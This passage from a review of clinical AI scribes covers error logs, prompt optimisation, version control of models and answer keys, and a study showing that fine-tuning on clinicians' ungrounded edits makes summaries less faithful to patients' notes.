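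The team repeated the test with corrections from only half of the trials to find out whether the system had merely memorised answers. Accuracy on the other half still rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%. But F1 on one group of 17 questions, about drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system applied a program it had learned for a neighbouring group of questions. The overall average hid this failure, and the researchers now consider expert approval of every learned rule essential.

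An error log can also supply examples for a checker. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, stored expert-labelled errors from the MEDEC texts in a searchable database and added the ten most similar examples to the prompt for each new text. False alarms were about 15% lower than with ten random examples, and the share of faulty sentences found was 5% to 10% higher. The database held only training texts, so the checker could not look up the test answers.

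A program can also rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that score best. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026), error-checking prompts tuned this way on exam-style texts also worked on real notes, with fewer false alarms but slightly more missed errors. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025) applies the method to answering questions from clinical notes, tuning one prompt for selecting evidence and another for writing the answer. Both improved on the baselines, but the score for the second prompt included ROUGE and BLEU, which track correctness poorly. The choice of score matters because the program optimises the prompt for whatever the score measures.

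### New errors and version control

A fix for omissions can easily cause hallucinations. Asgari's rule that a note must always state whether the patient has drug allergies makes sense for the ramipril consultation, in which the patient mentioned an allergy. But if nobody mentions allergies, a model that follows the rule may write "no known allergies". The re-test therefore needs to include consultations in which allergies never come up. Verma and colleagues saw this effect when they divided the plan into sections for the body's organ systems. The models sometimes filled in the sections for hormones and blood when nobody had discussed them, and one note ruled out a blood transfusion that nobody had mentioned.

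Each fixed error can become a permanent test case for later versions. Clinicians can also write down in advance what a document must contain. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, they chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital stays, and a panel of models then checked every new version against the 90 facts. The share of key facts present in GPT-4o's summaries rose from 48% with a single prompt to 65% with a workflow that drafts a summary from the first and last notes and then works through the others in date order. The test doesn't cover facts that the clinicians didn't choose, and it detects an invented statement only if it contradicts one of the 90, so reviewers still need to read some whole documents.

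The version number should identify the model, the documents in the knowledge base, the search settings and the note template as well as the prompt, because a change to any of them can change the output. Developers don't control all of these. For example, a supplier discontinued one of the two best models in the intensive care study. Guidelines change too, and *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, lists version control and performance after guideline updates among the things to evaluate. If a developer adds a new edition of a guideline and leaves the old one in the knowledge base, the software may retrieve either.

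The reference answers need version tracking as well. *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of 400 questions about hospital records, began with answers that a language model had written and no physician had reviewed. The researchers corrected 54 of them for the second version, which they used for all their results. They have since identified 55 more that need fixing and drafted corrections for 46 of them. A system could therefore appear to improve or decline between two tests only because someone corrected the answer key. The researchers released both versions, so others can check which answers changed.

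## Learning from clinicians' edits

The prompt feedback loop depends on reviewers who log errors, and their time is expensive. Clinicians who use an AI scribe already correct its drafts every day, and the software can save both versions. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, describe this review as an expert evaluation of every visit at no extra cost. They work at Knowtex, which sells clinical documentation software and trains its models on clinicians' corrections.

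An error log gives each error a category and a severity grade, but an edit shows only that someone changed the text. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, sorted 713 edited passages from 200 notes drafted by two commercial scribes. One clinician had changed the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg". The draft was plainly wrong, but the researchers had no recordings, so they couldn't tell whether the clinician had said "500 mg" aloud or looked it up afterwards. In the first case the scribe made a mistake that a developer could fix, but in the second it never received the dose.

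Guo, Hu and colleagues asked 30 clinicians at the same Californian health system why they edit AI-drafted notes (*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 2026). Many edits corrected errors, but clinicians made others to satisfy insurers, protect themselves legally or suit their personal taste. One clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the patient turns out to have it. A neurosurgeon adds the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried, because insurers ask for it before they approve an operation.

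Edits do not always improve a document. In Kyoto, specialists rated edited drafts higher than unedited ones. But in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an independent panel found no significant improvement in diagnoses or management plans after physicians edited an AI system's notes.

### Atomic edits and three distinctions

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) propose a way to pick out the edits that a model can learn from. They first divide the changes to a document into atomic edits, each the smallest change that reflects a single intention of the clinician. An atomic edit can affect several places in the text. If a doctor deletes ramipril from the list of medicines and changes the plan to "stop ramipril", the two changes are one atomic edit.

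Suppose that the doctor in the ramipril consultation corrects the scribe's draft to read:

> Dry cough 3/52, no fever. Chest clear. Cough probably caused by ramipril. Childhood rash with penicillin. Kidney function normal last month. Plan: stop ramipril, start losartan, review in four weeks.

This version contains six atomic edits:

| Edit | Clinical or non-clinical | Grounded or ungrounded | Global or personal |
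|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue ramipril" becomes "stop ramipril" | Clinical | Grounded | Global |
| Penicillin rash added | Clinical | Grounded | Global |
| "Non-smoker" deleted | Clinical | Grounded, because nothing in the transcript supports the deleted words | Global |
| Kidney function added | Clinical | Ungrounded | Probably global |
| "Caused" becomes "probably caused" | Clinical | Grounded | Debatable |
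| "For three weeks" becomes "3/52", a British shorthand | Non-clinical | Does not apply | Personal |

An edit is clinical if it changes what the document says about the patient, and non-clinical if it changes only layout or style. Jeong and colleagues divide clinical edits into corrections of factual errors, corrections of omissions, removal of inessential detail, changes in how specific a statement is, and changes in how certain it is. An edit is grounded if the model's input can explain it, global if most clinicians would make it to the same draft, and personal if it reflects one clinician's habits.

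The kidney result is true and useful, since the doctor saw it in the patient's record, but the scribe received only the conversation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the output a developer wants. If the example output contains a kidney result that the input lacks, the model can match the example only by learning to write a plausible result. It may then do the same for a patient whose kidneys nobody has tested.

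### How often edits add outside information

To find out what clinicians change, Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 anonymised visits from an AI scribe used at several American institutions between 2023 and 2026. They looked at the assessment and plan, the part of the note that gives the diagnosis and next steps. A language model split the clinicians' changes into atomic edits and described the likely intention behind each one. These descriptions are guesses, because nobody asked the clinicians.

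An automatic labeller flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one ungrounded edit. One of the researchers reviewed 20 notes and judged 80% of the flags correct, so an estimated 45.6% of the notes (0.57 × 0.80) contain such an edit. Because the review covered only 20 notes, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which puts the estimate between 32% and 54%. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes the labeller did not flag. Even at 32%, about a third of these notes would be unsafe to use as training examples without checking.

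### Training on raw and filtered edits

Real edits are private, so the team simulated them on the hospital course section of discharge summaries, using MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised hospital records. The experiment had five steps:

1. Three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each drafted hospital courses from the patients' earlier notes. The team started with 5,821 admissions and dropped those whose notes were too long for the model.
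2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content of the summary that a clinician had written at the time, and then to match its style.
3. GPT-5.5 compared the draft with the edited version, listed the atomic edits and labelled each one, using the patient's notes to judge whether it was grounded.
4. The team made three sets of training examples. One kept every edit. Another undid the ungrounded edits, and the strictest also undid the personal ones.
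5. The team fine-tuned each model separately on each set and tested it on other patients.

Because the clinicians who wrote the original summaries knew things that the notes lack, the simulated edits also contain outside information.

The table shows the results for two of the models. MEDCON measures the overlap between the medical terms in a model's summary and those in the clinician's, from 0 to 1. For this comparison, the team edited the clinicians' summaries to remove claims that the notes did not support. The supported share is an automatic estimate of the proportion of a summary's claims that the notes support. Accuracy is the PDSQI-9 item, scored from 1 to 5.

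| Model | Training | MEDCON | Supported share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 0.229 | 86.4% | 2.32 |
| | All edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 |
| | Without ungrounded edits | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Qwen | None | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.39 |
| | All edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| | Without ungrounded edits | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Training on all edits made the summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the notes. Llama's MEDCON score, for example, rose from 0.290 to 0.363 while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. MEDCON doesn't measure agreement with the patient's notes, so a developer who looked only at that score would have released a worse model. When the ungrounded edits were left out, Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all of the MEDCON gain. Gemma's accuracy improved. Qwen lost only a little grounding, even though its summaries grew from 109 to 220 words.

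The team also removed random subsets of Qwen's ungrounded edits. The supported share rose from 75.3% with none removed to 78.3% with 30% removed, 81.1% with 50%, 82.8% with 75% and 88.0% with all removed, while MEDCON stayed between 0.371 and 0.382. The ungrounded edits therefore caused most of the drop in supported share and contributed almost nothing to the gain in MEDCON. The result also suggests that an imperfect filter is still worth using. But a real labeller's misses are not random, and it probably misses the most plausible additions, which readers are also least likely to question.

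Fine-tuning on the clinicians' original summaries also reduced grounding in all three models, so the simulated editing alone did not cause the problem.

Also undoing personal edits in the training data had mixed results. For Qwen and Llama, this training set produced the best-grounded summaries of the three, but a smaller gain in MEDCON and similar measures.

### What the experts checked

Nurse practitioners with experience of hospital care checked samples of the work, three to each item. They judged all 25 simulated edits they saw to be reasonable. They had been told that an edit could be reasonable even if they would not make it themselves, so this is only weak evidence that the edits resemble real ones.

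They also labelled 25 edits using two of the distinctions. For grounding, they compared the automatic labels with clinicians' verdicts from the VeriFact study.

| Distinction | Automatic label matched the experts | Experts unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 75% (18 of 24) | 84% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 75% to 80%, depending on the model | 63% to 65% |
| Global or personal | 52% (13 of 25) | 64% |

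The labeller had called almost equal numbers of the sampled edits global and personal, so 52% is about chance level. The stricter filter therefore removed a somewhat arbitrary set of edits, which may explain its mixed results.

The nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients without knowing which model wrote each one. The model trained on all edits was less well grounded than the untrained model for eight patients and better grounded for two. When the ungrounded edits were left out of training, the trained model was better for three patients, equal for six and worse for one. When the personal edits were also left out, it was better for five, equal for one and worse for four. If two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, would still occur about 11% of the time, so ten patients are too few to settle the question alone. The comparison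 agrees with the automatic scores, which cover many more patients.

### How far the result carries

GPT-5.5 both made and labelled the simulated edits, and it may detect its own additions more easily than a clinician's. The team repeated the labelling and filtering with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with GPT-5.5 on whether to keep or undo an edit about 82% of the time. With Claude as the filter, Qwen's accuracy was 2.85, much better than the 1.94 without a filter but clearly below the untrained model's 3.39. Filtering helped with either model, but how much grounding the trained model lost depended on which one did the filtering.

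The simulated edits also differ from real ones. They lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, whereas final notes at the Californian health system were slightly shorter than the drafts. GPT-5.5 also had a finished summary to copy from, while a busy clinician may miss errors. If the clinician overlooks "continue ramipril", the phrase stays in the training example, and the filter can't remove it because it only undoes edits. Real edited notes would need a separate check for errors that nobody corrected.

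Most of the researchers are affiliated with Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, and outsiders can't check the 45% figure because the data are private. Abridge has an interest in showing that edits are valuable, but the warning about raw edits counts against the easiest way to use them. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) reports that Abridge's models do not learn automatically from edits. Clinicians take part in each update, and others compare notes from the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

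### Tailoring drafts to one clinician

Discarding personal edits wastes information that clinicians want the software to use. The clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed asked for control over length and content, and the researchers recommend "controlled learning from prior edits". A doctor who changes every paragraph into bullet points shouldn't have to keep doing so. Jeong and colleagues agree, but leave the problem for later work.

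The objection is sound when edits are used to train a shared model, because every other doctor then gets one doctor's shorthand too. A developer could instead store the shorthand in that doctor's own template or prompt. Knowtex says it customises drafts from each clinician's signed notes and edits, but Kang and Zhang do not report how much this helps.

Edits used to tailor notes to one doctor still need the grounding check. If a doctor often adds "heart sounds normal" after examining patients in silence, a system that learned this as a habit would write it for a patient whose heart the doctor never examined. Tailoring is safest for layout, abbreviations and length, though a doctor's preference for short notes could lead the system to drop allergies.

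It is harder to tell whether edits to hedging reflect a fault in the product or a doctor's habit. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians reworded AI drafts, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, and that the pattern differed between vendors. If many doctors soften the same product's diagnoses, the product probably states them too confidently and the developer should change it for everyone, but if only one doctor does, it is more likely a habit.

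### Other uses of edits

Edits can be useful even if no model is trained on them. Grounded clinical edits can supply candidates for an error log, each with a suggested correction, and a reviewer can then add the category and severity. Ungrounded edits show what information the system lacks. If doctors keep adding laboratory results, the developer should consider connecting the scribe to the patient's record. Edits have to be labelled quickly because the recording may be deleted. The health network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps audio and transcripts for 30 days.

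A hospital can also track the edit rate over time. If edits to medicines rise suddenly after a software update, the hospital has good reason to inspect the new version. Changes in the rate are more informative than the rate itself because clinicians edit so differently. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 of 207 clinicians changed about eight times as many everyday terms as the typical group did. Specialties differ too. In the Davis pilot, ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words, compared with 8% in family practice. A hospital should therefore compare each clinician's edit rate with their own earlier rate.

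The rate also depends on the formula. Small and colleagues counted the fewest character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divided by the length of the longer text, so additions count. Kang and Zhang measure the share of the draft that survives, which additions don't affect. Over more than a million signed notes, they report 97.99%, or at least 95.7% if formatting changes count as edits. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians deleted only 2,274 of the 44,589 drafted words, so about 95% survived, but they added 18,140 words, roughly four for every ten in the drafts.

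A draft can also have a high survival rate despite containing a dangerous error. A doctor who changed only "continue" to "stop" in the ramipril note would keep 22 of its 23 words, or 96%, and a doctor who missed the error would keep all of them.

Drafts that clinicians abandon can be missing from the figures. In Aslim's data, physicians kept the AI-written note in only 29% of sessions, and the 83% of text they left unchanged covers only those notes. Kang and Zhang do not publish the share of drafts that clinicians signed, or how much of the final notes the scribe wrote. They acknowledge that, without these figures, readers can't tell whether clinicians accepted real clinical content or standard phrases that they never meant to change.

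Physicians in Aslim's study left more of the text unchanged as they gained experience. Aslim and colleagues interpret this as growing skill in working with the scribe. They may be right, since some clinicians interviewed in California now say examination findings aloud so that the scribe can record them. But less careful review or a better product could also explain the trend, as with the unedited notes in the Davis pilot.

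Kang and Zhang suggest comparing edits with the time spent on review. If a doctor signs long notes unchanged within seconds, nobody has checked them, even if the survival rate is high. A long review time is weaker evidence that someone did check, because a note can stay open on the screen for ten minutes while the doctor talks to the next patient.
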